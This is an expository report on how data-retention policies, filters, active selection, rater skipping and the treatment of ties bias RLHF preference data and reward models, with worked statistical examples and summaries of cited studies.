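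The exception for thumbs, which lets a company keep rated conversations from users who opt out of training, can badly mislead an analyst. Suppose users who allow training have 100,000 conversations, users who opt out have 50,000, and both groups rate 1%. The company may keep all 100,000 from the first group, of which 1,000 have ratings, but only the 500 rated ones from the second. In that log, people who opted out appear to rate every conversation. An analyst who uses inverse propensity weighting, which weights each rating by 1 divided by its feedback propensity, would give the first group's ratings a weight of 100 and the second group's a weight of 1. The people who opted out would then supply 0.5% of the total weight instead of a third. The company could fix this by keeping a count of their conversations, without any text.

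Google's rule includes neighbouring chats that received no feedback, but they all come from a day when something prompted the user to send feedback. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it probably also prevents an analyst from telling whether 100 ratings came from 100 people or from one.

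A user opens a temporary chat before seeing any answer, so the choice can depend on the topic but hardly on the quality of the answer. The choice to delete a chat or save a temporary one comes later and can depend on both. OpenAI explains in its account of consumer data that a saved temporary ChatGPT conversation becomes an ordinary one and follows the account's training setting. If people save the chats that went well, the ones that enter the frame this way will look better than the rest. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

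### From eligible conversations to the raters' queue

A developer with permission to use a conversation can still withhold or alter it. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Anthropic uses tools to filter or obfuscate sensitive data, according to *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. Filtering will tend to remove more job applications and medical letters than requests for recipes. After obfuscation, a rater can still judge the conversation, but in a form the user never saw. Anthropic also leaves out the raw content of connected sources such as Google Drive, so anyone who later judges a summary of a user's document may be unable to check it against the original.

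Safety filters can move a conversation from one dataset to another. Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, even if the user hasn't agreed to general training. If the developer also spares ordinary raters from violent or sexual material, the reward model learns little about such conversations, including legitimate ones such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

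Language also limits which conversations raters can judge. Raters who read only English cannot judge an answer in Hungarian, and if they get a translation, they judge the translation. *compar:IA* (2026) describes an arena, run by the French government, where people compare two models' answers in French. It collects judgments that English-only raters cannot give, but the voters write their own prompts. *compar:IA* notes that an answer's style can sway these votes, that unconstrained prompts make this effect hard to separate from genuine preference, and that a model may seem better just because it is faster.

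Sampling rules are the last filter, since even a large company has people read only a fraction of the remaining conversations. Such filters can differ greatly, as two of InstructGPT's rules show. One excluded production customers, and the other capped each user at 200 prompts.

### Which filters a weight can undo

The cap of 200 prompts is the easy case. If the developer picks each user's 200 at random and records how many there were, a prompt from someone who wrote 10,000 had a 2% chance of selection. Counting it 50 times restores that user's share. (Whether one heavy user *should* count that much is a question about the target population, and the weights don't answer it.)

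Weighting can reverse the cap only if the rule was recorded and every prompt had some chance of being selected. InstructGPT's rule excluding production customers was clear, but no weight can undo it because those customers' prompts had no chance of selection. The same is true of a privacy filter that removes every prompt containing a home address, even if it logs the reason for each removal.

Opting out is harder to classify because the log records the setting but not the motive. If people opt out because they discuss their health, and the developer knows the topics of the missing chats, feedback may still be missing at random. If they opt out because they distrust the company, and people who distrust it also like its answers less, the missing judgments would have been less favorable than the recorded ones on the same topic. The three companies' pages give no figures on how many people opt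 out or why.

Where a contract or rule excludes a whole cell, overlap fails. The weight would be 1 divided by 0, and there are no judgments to multiply by it anyway. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, work out the error when a selection procedure never picks some set $I$ of the $N$ items in a pool. With $L_n$ as the loss on item $n$, their weighted estimate of the average loss falls short, on average, by

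$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n\in I}L_n .$$

Without dividing by the share of items covered, the estimate in effect gives the model a perfect score on every excluded item. Dividing by that share corrects this, but the estimate then depends on the excluded items resembling the included ones.

In the example of business and consumer conversations, the developer knows that code makes up 36% of all conversations but only 20% of the frame, so it can give consumer coding chats extra weight. This lowers the estimated satisfaction rate from 88% to 86.4%, but the true rate is 79.2%. The weighting uses consumers' coding chats to represent those of businesses, which would be fine if the two groups were equally satisfied with help on code. In this example they aren't, and the developer couldn't discover that from data inside the frame.

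### When people judge answers to their own questions

A reward model makes the same kind of substitution whenever it scores a conversation unlike those in its training data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a causal inference problem. A prompt with two answers is the treatment, like a drug in a trial, and the person's choice is the outcome. Each person has a *potential outcome* for every prompt and pair of answers, which is the choice they would make if they saw it. The data contains only the few choices they actually made.

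Three assumptions are enough to recover the average choice for every prompt and pair of answers. *Consistency* means the recorded choice is the one the person would make on seeing those texts. *Unconfoundedness* means the texts a person sees are unrelated to that person's potential choices. *Positivity*, a version of overlap, means every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

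Positivity cannot hold for individual texts, because nearly all possible texts never occur. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply it to features instead. If texts affect preferences only through a limited set of features, such as topic, accuracy and length, and every combination of those features can occur, then people's choices on the texts they saw predict the choices on new texts with the same features. For the business coders, the features of the conversation would have to capture everything that makes their preferences differ from consumers'.

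Unconfoundedness tends to fail when users judge the answers to their own prompts, as they do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they get. Laypeople rarely ask those questions, so their opinion of the jargon is missing from the data. A reward model trained without information about who asked can learn to favor jargon on those topics for everyone, though only the experts' preference was recorded.

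The first of two experiments used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. The preferred answer was the one with the higher value of ¼ truthfulness plus ¾ instruction-following, and the reward model was not given either score. Each training set had 15,000 pairs, in which the differences between the two answers on these qualities had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

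The second set of pairs is harder to begin with because the two qualities favor different responses, so the 6.7-point drop is the fairest measure of the damage. The drop comes from a shortage of informative examples. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the two qualities favor different responses in half of all pairs when the correlation is 0, but in only 14% when it is 0.9. No cell is empty here, so unlimited data would solve the problem. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

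The second experiment dealt with confounding. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people judged answers to requests for assistance by how helpful they were. In the other, they judged answers to attempts to provoke harmful behaviour by how harmless they were. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations and varied how often the type of prompt matched the judge's objective. They compared a simple reward model, which received the objective as an extra input, with an adversarial one. The adversarial model had a separate output for each objective, and its training discouraged it from keeping information from the text that would reveal the objective.

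| Prompts matching the judge's objective | Simple model, matching pairs | Adversarial model, matching pairs | Simple model, mismatched pairs | Adversarial model, mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 67.6% | 58.4% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 68.4% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

As confounding increased, accuracy on matching pairs rose. A developer testing on held-out data from the same product would see results close to those columns and conclude that the model had improved. The adversarial design helped as long as some mismatched pairs remained in training. At 100% confounding, none remained, and its accuracy was slightly lower than the simple model's and not far above the 50% expected by chance.

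The labels for mismatched pairs are synthetic, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Both models also had an advantage in the experiment because they received each judge's objective, which product logs rarely record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomly assigning prompts to a representative group of judges as the gold standard. Where that isn't possible, they suggest asking people to explain their choices.

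### When an algorithm chooses the pairs

Developers also create gaps on purpose. In *active learning*, an algorithm selects the items worth paying to label, and the rest go unjudged. The gap can be large, but the algorithm can record each item's probability of selection, which users' settings never provide. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) makes this point about methods that weight each selected item by the inverse of that probability.

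Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, use comparisons to work out which language model should answer which prompt. They start with random pairs of models, then draw each pair with a probability proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current estimate of how often the first model wins. If $p$ is 50%, 70% and 90% for three pairs, the chances of drawing them are about 45%, 38% and 16%. They keep the estimates away from 0 and 1, so no pair's chance reaches zero. Later they divide each prediction error by the probability of drawing that pair. They also fix in advance how much each pair counts towards the scores, so the ranking they aim for does not depend on the mix of pairs they draw.

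An algorithm that always takes the highest-ranked items gives every other item a zero probability of being selected. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues suggest selecting at random a small fraction of the time. They also found that correcting the selection bias improves estimates of a model's average loss and helps when training simple models such as linear regressions, but can be useless or even harmful when training neural networks. They argue that the bias can reduce overfitting. A developer might therefore apply the correction when evaluating a reward model but not when training it.

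Researchers disagree on which pairs are informative, so their methods leave gaps in different places. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, prefer moderate differences. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a method that picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. It had no consistent advantage over random selection and took about 20 times as long per cycle, though it did protect one small model from occasional collapses in general ability. They tested only this selection method, with AI judges and on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the result doesn't refute active learning in general. Still, random selection gives every pair the same known probability of being chosen, and a developer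 should want a clear gain before giving that up.

Selection can also bias the results of an AI judge that looked reliable. Suppose a judge overstates people's preference for the longer answer by 10 points on easy pairs and understates it by 10 on hard ones. On an even mix, the errors cancel. If the algorithm selects 80% hard pairs, the judge understates the preference by 6 points on average. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such errors can make a reward model diverge from human preferences even after calibration on reference data. The paper's method accounts for the judge's likely errors when choosing pairs. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, it reduced a proxy measure of the resulting policy's shortfall by 29% compared with a similar method that ignored those errors.

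The recorded probability covers only the decision to send a pair to raters. If the algorithm favours near-ties and raters skip them, the raters' decisions to label or skip need to be recorded separately.

### A record of the filters

An auditor can fill in the table below once for each cell, such as business coding. Each share should be a percentage of the conversations that reached that stage, so that the pass rates can be multiplied. For example, if three stages pass 60%, 75% and 90%, then 40.5% of the conversations remain. If any stage removes 100% of a cell, overlap fails for that cell, whatever the last column contains.

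| Stage | Rule | Share removed | Is the reason logged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and API traffic | Contract excludes it unless the customer opts in | ___% | Account type: ___ Reason for opting in: ___ |
| Training setting | User opts out, or never opts in | ___% | Setting and date: ___ Motive: ___ |
| Temporary chats | User chooses before the answer | ___% | Count without text: ___ Later saved: ___ |
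| Deleted chats | User chooses after the answer | ___% | Time of deletion: ___ Already reviewed: ___ |
| Personal data | Filter removes or masks text | ___% | Removed or masked: ___ Type of data: ___ |
| Safety filter | Classifier diverts the conversation | ___% | Category and score: ___ |
| Protection of raters | Developer withholds disturbing content | ___% | Category: ___ |
| Language | No rater reads it | ___% | Detected language: ___ |
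| Sampling | Random draw or cap per user | ___% | Selection probability: ___ |
| Active selection | Algorithm chooses the pairs | ___% | Probability at the time of the draw: ___ |

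## When paid raters skip, abstain or run out of time

A conversation that passes every filter reaches a paid rater, who may still not judge it. Raters *skip* a task when they pass over it and *abstain* when they state that they cannot judge it. An interface may have one button for both, or no button for either, so an auditor should first find out which options the raters had.

### What each option leaves in the log

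*Uni-RLHF* (2024) describes a platform for collecting human feedback on the behaviour of simulated agents. Crowdworkers watch two video clips and choose left, right or equal. The option's description reserves "equal" for clips that perform similarly, but the instructions also let workers choose it when they cannot decide. Ties and abstentions therefore share one code in the log and cannot be separated from that column alone.

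| Interface | What an undecided rater may do | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Guess, or close the page | An ordinary preference, or nothing |
| Left, right or "equal" | Click "equal" | A tie |
| "Cannot judge" button | Click it | An abstention |
| Skip button | Move on to the next task | A skip, or no row if the software stores only judgments |
| Hard time limit | Hurry, guess or run out of time | A late guess, or an expired task |

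Forcing raters to choose produces a preference for every completed task, but some of those preferences may be guesses. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about tax law and only 60 of them understand the question. Of those 60, 45 prefer answer $a$. If the other 40 skip, $a$ gets 75% of the recorded judgments. If they have to choose and split evenly, $a$ gets 65%, and its log-odds fall from 1.10 to 0.62. Neither figure necessarily matches what all 100 would have said if they had understood the question, but if the skips are recorded, the developer knows that the result is based on 60 people.

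*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists forced ratings as a common annotation failure. It recommends offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option and tracking how often raters use it, without penalising them for doing so. Heavy use may mean the items are ambiguous or the criteria are unclear.

### People abstain more on harder items

The clearest figures on abstention and difficulty come from a classification task. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, analysed a dataset in which ten people each saw the same 2,999 consumer complaints and could either assign a product category or abstain. Individual annotators labelled between about 75% and 97% of the complaints.

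The researchers measured difficulty by a classifier's uncertainty about each complaint. Annotators labelled 97.2% of the easiest tenth of complaints and 82.7% of the hardest tenth. The abstention rate therefore rose about sixfold, from 2.8% to 17.3%, but the labelling rate fell by only 14.5 percentage points. The gap in labelling rates between the most and least willing annotators was larger, at about 22 percentage points.

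Each complaint has a correct category, whereas two answers from a language model may be equally good. Raters plausibly also abstain more on close comparisons, but this dataset cannot show whether they do. If they do, the threshold effect applies, and the reward model preserves the order of the answers but overstates the differences between them.

### Learning from an abstention

Christiano and colleagues (2017) left incomparable pairs out of their database, so their reward model learned nothing from those pairs. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) tried to predict when people would be unable to answer. They were teaching a simulated car how its user wanted it to drive. They showed the user two trajectories and asked which one the user preferred, and which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, mattered most to that preference.

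In one version, users could reply "I don't know" to the question about features. The program assumed they would do so whenever all seven features were about equally likely replies, and it used this assumption when choosing what to ask, to avoid wasting questions. But when a user did say "I don't know", the program learned only from the comparison.

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan treat the abstention itself as evidence. Let $U(Z)$ be the classifier's uncertainty about an item with recorded features $Z$. They measure it by entropy, which is 0 when the classifier is certain and, with two categories, 0.69 when both are equally likely. In the simplest version of their model, the chance that an annotator gives a label is

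$$P(R=1\mid Z)=\sigma\big(\eta_0+\eta_1 U(Z)\big).$$

A negative $\eta_1$ means people abstain more on uncertain items. The method fits the classifier and the two $\eta$ values together to maximize the probability of the whole record. Each labelled item contributes the probability of getting a label times the probability of that particular label, and each abstention contributes $1-P(R=1\mid Z)$.

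In one of their simulations, $\eta_0$ is 1.786 and $\eta_1$ is −5. An annotator then labels 69% of the items for which the classifier gives one category a 95% probability, but only 16% of those for which it gives two categories 50% each. This makes an abstention 2.7 times as likely on the evenly split items. An abstention therefore suggests that the choice may be close, without indicating which category is right. If annotators keep abstaining on items where the classifier's confidence is high, fitting the model will lower that confidence.

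The gains were small. In a simulation with 900 label requests and a moderate link between uncertainty and abstention, counting the information in a possible abstention when choosing items cut the avoidable error by about 23%, or only 0.011 percentage points. The researchers also replayed the complaints data, keeping each annotator's real abstentions but replacing every label given with the correct category. After 600 requests beyond a starting set of 300, their method had an error rate of 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for a simpler method that only allowed for the risk of getting no label and 24.7% for random selection. At 150 requests, just picking the most uncertain complaints worked best.

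Despite the word "informative" in the title, the method assumes that labels are missing at random, meaning that once the features are known, an annotator's decision to abstain does not depend further on the true category. Rubin's other condition, that the labels and the gaps have separate parameters, fails because the classifier's parameters affect both. If the model is correct, ignoring the abstentions would lose some information but would not bias the classifier. If raters skip because of the verdict they would have given, however, ignoring the skips can bias it.

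### Skipping to protect an accuracy score

In *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) report on 160 hours of observation at two outsourcing centres in India. The annotators' work included matching products for price comparisons and checking the bills of shops without tills. One annotator could not tell whether a listing was for a film or a video game. Her colleagues took turns reading it, but none was sure. One colleague then told her to "just skip the task", because a drop in accuracy would mean a meeting and a lecture.

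The advice made sense under the centres' rules. Whenever a quality checker changed a verdict, the centre counted an error against the annotator, and accuracy went into a performance score from 1 to 4. Skipping an item avoided the risk of an error. If everyone skips the same ambiguous items, whether a label is missing depends on the item, and the training data loses many of the cases a model could learn about ambiguity from.

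An accuracy score could do more damage when raters are judging preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a cautious answer and 40% a direct one, and they all know that the checkers like caution. Those who prefer the cautious answer submit 95% of the time. Those who prefer the direct one expect to be marked wrong, so they submit only 70% of the time. The cautious answer then gets 67% of the recorded judgments. This is the log-odds shift that occurs when giving feedback depends on the verdict, and here it is about 0.31 towards the answer the checkers are thought to like. The film-or-game incident involved the same incentive, but it doesn't show this effect because nobody there had a verdict to hide.

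The incident also suggests that skips may not be independent. Several people contributed to that skip, but the centres' records tied each task to a single annotator. If colleagues at neighbouring desks discuss an item and all skip it, the log will look as if several people separately found it difficult, even though their skips came from one conversation.

### Skipping for lack of expertise

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge legal work written by a language model, and allowed them to skip tasks outside their expertise. Skip rates ranged from 0% to 8% on eleven litigation tasks and from 8% to 19% on twelve transactional tasks, which concern matters such as mergers and share offerings.

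Slow tasks do not explain the difference. Nobody skipped an analysis of trial documents that took a median of 18 minutes, but lawyers skipped a question about a proxy filing 12.5% of the time, although it took only about 5 minutes. A method that treats every skip as a sign that the two answers are close would go wrong here, because a litigator may skip a merger memo without knowing how close the answers are.

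The lawyers who remain are more likely to be specialists. The developer may want this if the aim is to judge legal accuracy. But if the reward model should also reflect what other readers find clear, the data will underrepresent readers who want something different from specialists. A record of each rater's field would show this imbalance.

The study did prevent one kind of selective skipping. Each lawyer alternated between comparing answers and scoring them against a rubric. Scoring took more than twice as long, but lawyers could not avoid it by skipping tasks, because a skip did not change which method came next.

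### Working against the clock

Hourly targets give raters a reason to skip slow tasks. At one of the Indian centres, a team leader told annotators to finish at least 25 items an hour before going to lunch. On a mapping project, a trial run suggested a target of 50 tasks an hour, but the client might push for 60 or 70. Raising the target from 50 to 70 would cut the time per task from 72 seconds to about 51. A senior manager objected that people who repeat the same task every day cannot keep up their first-hour pace. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues show why such targets would fail to account for fatigue, but not how many judgments are lost to it.

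A rater in a hurry can also submit a verdict without reading everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured how much raters skip, using 1,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They blurred the text so that participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three of the 300 participants judged each pair. On average, participants skipped 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. Most of the skipped words were near the end.

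De Langis and colleagues suspect that people often recognise the worse answer early and stop reading, but the data would look similar if people rejected an answer because they had missed its best part. Annotators read almost the same share of words when two of them agreed (58%) as when they disagreed (57%), which suggests that partial reading did little to reduce agreement. But agreement is a weak check, because if all three annotators stop before a wrong final sentence, they can agree on a verdict without having read that sentence.

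If a rater judges an answer without reading its last paragraph, the log still records the judgment as complete, with $R=1$. A reward model trained on many such judgments may learn too little about how answers end. Scroll position and time spent on each part of an answer would give a rough idea of what raters read. The mouse method, which tracks the pointer as raters read, gives a better idea but slows them down. It also counts a word as read only if the pointer stays on it for at least 160 milliseconds, so short words such as "the" can appear as skipped.

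A hard time limit removes the whole judgment when a rater runs out of time. In the same study, annotators who disagreed spent 338 milliseconds per word, about 7% more than the 315 spent by those who agreed, so a limit might remove slightly more of the contested comparisons. It would do more damage if one verdict took much more work than the other.

Some raters may run two programs and find that the tidier one fails, while others only read the code. Running the programs takes longer, so a time limit mostly removes the raters who found the failure.

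Elapsed time is an unreliable measure of effort. Yang and colleagues encouraged lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgment, and the median was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 for a rubric. Yet 56 judgments had recorded times of more than 30 minutes, and the longest was 3,244 minutes (54 hours), presumably because someone had left the page open. The researchers kept these judgments but excluded their times from the total. An automatic 30-minute limit would have discarded all 56, whether the lawyer was struggling with the case or had stepped away.

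### Raters who stop altogether

Judgments are also missing because raters never open some tasks, and the lawyers' data allows a rough estimate of how many. Each of the 51 lawyers had a list of 30 tasks, for a total of 1,530. Each completed task produced three judgments, so the dataset's 3,069 judgments represent 1,023 completed tasks, which leaves 507 not completed. If the lawyers skipped about a tenth of the tasks they reached, they skipped roughly 110 of those 507 and never reached the other 390 or so.

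Each lawyer's list was in a random order, so stopping early did not systematically leave particular tasks with fewer judgments. But it gave more weight to the lawyers who kept going, since someone who finished the list supplied ten times as many judgments as someone who stopped after three tasks. If those who keep going have different preferences, this is again the group effect. If everyone had worked through the tasks in the same order, the later tasks would also have had judgments only from the people who kept going.

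A log of skips would not record any of this, so the developer also needs the list of tasks each rater received, the order of those tasks, and the last one the rater opened.

### Distress

Raters may see many prompts about abuse, suicide or violence in a day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that sustained distress may change which answers raters prefer. They predict that raters under strain will favour answers that immediately validate the user's feelings and are slow to redirect the conversation towards practical help.

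Suppose strain raises the chance of preferring such an answer from 50% to 65%, and a fifth of all judgments come from raters under strain. The answer then gets 53% of the judgments overall and a score lead of 0.12. Shared working conditions would make this shift harder to measure. With groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones.

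These figures are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain has changed anyone's preference judgments. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where reporters and researchers have documented repeated exposure to disturbing material and little support. They show that the effect is possible and worth testing for, and they describe an audit to test for it. The audit's pilot study examines the outputs of public models, so it could detect a style of answer but not trace it to the raters.

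Distress could also stop raters from giving judgments at all. A rater might skip prompts about suicide, take longer breaks after them, or leave the job. If the most affected raters skip the most prompts, the remaining judgments will come mostly from people who find the material less upsetting and who may prefer different answers.

Skipping could also hide the shift from an auditor. In the example above, suppose the raters under strain skip half of the distressing prompts while the others skip none. The strained raters then supply 11% of the judgments on those prompts instead of 20%, and the validating answer gets 51.7% instead of 53%. The labels look closer to normal even though the raters are under just as much strain.

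Dropout could have the opposite effect and shift the average preference when no individual rater's preferences have changed. If raters who dislike effusive answers tend to leave after two hours, the average preference will move towards effusive answers late in the session. Comparing each rater's early and late judgments avoids mistaking this for a change in individual preferences, but requires rater IDs, which public datasets often lack.

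### Telling the causes apart

All of these causes can leave the same blank in the data. An auditor with more than a count of blanks can look for the following patterns.

| Possible cause | What to log | Pattern that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The two answers are close | Estimated score difference when the rater saw the pair | Skips rise as the difference shrinks |
| Lack of expertise | Topic, rater's field and experience | Raters skip topics outside their own field |
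| Fear of a marked error | Dates of error notices, accuracy score | A rater skips more after an error notice |
| Hourly target | Length of the task, progress towards the target | Raters skip long tasks when they are behind |
| Hard time limit | Opening time, active time, expiry | Many judgments arrive just before the limit |
| Partial reading | Scroll position, time on each section | Raters submit before reaching the end |
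| Fatigue | Position in the session, breaks | Skips rise during a session and fall after a break |
| Dropout | Assigned list, order, last task opened | Tasks after a certain point remain unopened |
| Distress | Recent share of sensitive prompts, breaks | Skips rise after such prompts, even on neutral ones |

The patterns can overlap, because a tired rater who is behind on a target is also more likely to skip a hard comparison. Asking raters why they skipped each comparison helps, but a rater who skips to protect an accuracy score has good reason to choose "task unclear".

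## When ties and disagreements are thrown away

Some submitted judgments never reach the reward model because developers remove them. Developers drop ties, filter out items on which raters disagree, exclude raters who look unreliable, and reduce several votes on one item to the majority's choice. In each case the feedback indicator $R$ depends on the labels. If a developer drops ties, every tie has a feedback propensity of zero, so the feedback is missing not at random by construction, even if no rater skipped anything.

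Unlike the gaps left when users give no feedback, these gaps come from a rule the developer knows, and the developer can recover the missing values until someone deletes the raw votes.

### What the deletions do to the scores

Discarding ties can remove a large share of the data. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had four language models answer 100 legal questions, each with six different sets of documents, which makes 3,600 pairs of answers. An AI judge labelled the answers and the researchers discarded the ties, which left 1,220 pairs. Half of the document sets lacked the information needed, and for those the result depended only on whether each model declined to answer. If one of the four models declines, three of the six pairs have a winner. If all four decline, or all four make something up, every pair is a tie. The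 dataset therefore loses the questions that every model handled well along with those that every model got wrong.

Human datasets have similar gaps. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original release of HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored each answer, left out samples with high disagreement.

To see what such rules do, suppose 60% of all potential raters prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, a difference of 0.41 on the log-odds scale. A reward model trained on many pairs like this one would learn the following.

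| Rule | Pairs kept | Pairs won by $a$ | Implied difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every vote | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of three raters | 100% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Majority of five raters | 100% | 68% | 0.77 |
| Only unanimous panels of three | 28% | 77% | 1.22 |
| Only unanimous panels of five | 9% | 88% | 2.03 |

A unanimity rule turns odds of $p/(1-p)$ into $p^n/(1-p)^n$, so it multiplies the log-odds by the number of raters, $n$. If every pair had three raters, this would amount to tripling the optimisation pressure $\beta$, and a developer could undo it with a stronger penalty. But if panels range from three to five raters, the rule multiplies the log-odds by different amounts on different pairs, even when opinion is equally divided on them.

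Counting every vote avoids the stretching but is still a choice about whose views matter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many people doesn't recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score reflects an aggregation rule, which depends on the sampling, the model of the labels and the loss.

### What a tie is worth

The simplest way to keep a tie is to count it as half a win for each answer. Earlier chatbot rankings did this, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). The alternative is to extend the Bradley–Terry model to give ties their own probability. Statisticians have had two ways to do this for over fifty years.

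Rao and Kupper (1967) used the threshold model that described abstentions on close comparisons, with a tie in place of an abstention. If $d$ is the score of $a$ minus the score of $b$ and $t$ is the threshold, then

$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma(d-t),\qquad P(b\succ a)=\sigma(-d-t),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie.

Davidson (1970) started from a different requirement, which was that the ratio of $a$'s wins to $b$'s wins should depend only on their scores, however many ties there are. He also wanted ties to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. This gives

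$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}+2\nu\sqrt{e^{s_a}e^{s_b}}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu\sqrt{e^{s_a}e^{s_b}}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}+2\nu\sqrt{e^{s_a}e^{s_b}}},$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. With $t=0$ or $\nu=0$, there are no ties and both models reduce to Bradley–Terry.

Suppose 100 raters split as in the abstention example, with 50 preferring $a$, 12 preferring $b$ and 38 calling it a tie. In the Rao–Kupper model, $d-t=\log(50/50)=0$ and $-d-t=\log(12/88)=-1.99$, so $d$ and $t$ are both about 1. The other treatments give different results for the same votes.

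| Treatment of the 38 ties | Calculation | Difference between $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | $\log(50/12)$ | 1.43 |
| Half a win each | $\log(69/31)$ | 0.80 |
| Rao–Kupper | $t=1.0$ | 1.0 |
| Davidson | $\nu=0.78$ | 1.43 |

Whether dropping ties does harm depends on how people come to declare them. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that the remaining votes still follow the logistic curve in Davidson's model, but not in the Rao–Kupper model. A developer who drops ties therefore gets correct score differences if people declare ties as Davidson's model describes, and inflated ones if they do so as the Rao–Kupper model describes.

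The votes on a single pair cannot distinguish the Rao–Kupper model from the Davidson model, because either can fit them perfectly. With a third answer, the models' predictions can differ. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ by 50 votes to 12 with 38 ties, and $b$ beats $c$ by the same result. For $a$ against $c$, the Rao–Kupper model then predicts 22% ties and the Davidson model 26%. Detecting a gap that small would take a thousand votes or more, though a developer could pool them from many such triples.

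Removing the tie button has the opposite effect from dropping ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that people follow the Rao–Kupper model and choose at random when an interface won't let them declare a tie. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model then understates every difference, by at most

$$\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta},\qquad \theta=e^{t}.$$

On average, random choices split the ties evenly, so a true difference of 1 comes out as 0.80, as in the half-a-win row.

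### Tests of tie-aware training

Most of the experiments use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's implied score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. Developers usually remove near-ties before training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs of similar answers.

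Chen and colleagues tested whether discarding ties is wise. For translation, they had a model write 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They treated the best and worst versions as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner, made translations worse, which supports the usual practice. But when they replaced the Bradley–Terry model inside DPO with either of two models that allow for ties, adding the same pairs did not make translations worse, and the trained model stayed closer to its starting point for the same quality. The results for summarisation were similar.

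Chen and colleagues' results on new translation pairs are more directly relevant to reward models. They used the implied scores to classify each pair as clear or tied. With the lightest of three penalties, a model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87.1% of the clear pairs and 33.1% of the tied ones, compared with 74.5% and 71.7% for the Rao–Kupper version. On tied pairs, the first model's score differences averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13, against 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version. The model trained without ties therefore tended to score one of two equally good translations well above the other.

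Liu, Ge and Zhu tried to correct a dataset without ties by subtracting the bias their theorem predicts. On HH-RLHF, this raised a very small model's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4% at $\theta=5$, the best of three settings. A larger model trained with the correction won 56% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO according to one AI judge and 54% according to another.

It is doubtful that the correction worked for the reason the researchers give. Setting $\theta=5$ implies that raters call two equally good answers a tie two-thirds of the time, and still call 58% of pairs a tie when the true difference is 1. When the researchers had two language models look for ties in HH-RLHF, one found 847 and the other 3,553 among more than 160,000 pairs, or about 0.5% and 2%. The models may have missed some ties, but these rates are so far below the predicted ones that the correction may just be a useful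 change to the loss.

Neither paper used ties that people had declared. Results from other fields are also mixed. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which studied video generation, found that a plain Bradley–Terry model often gives tied pairs sizeable score differences, and switched to a tie-aware loss. *RENEW* (2026) used simulated preferences in small game worlds and found that dropping ties or labelling them 0.5 made little consistent difference.

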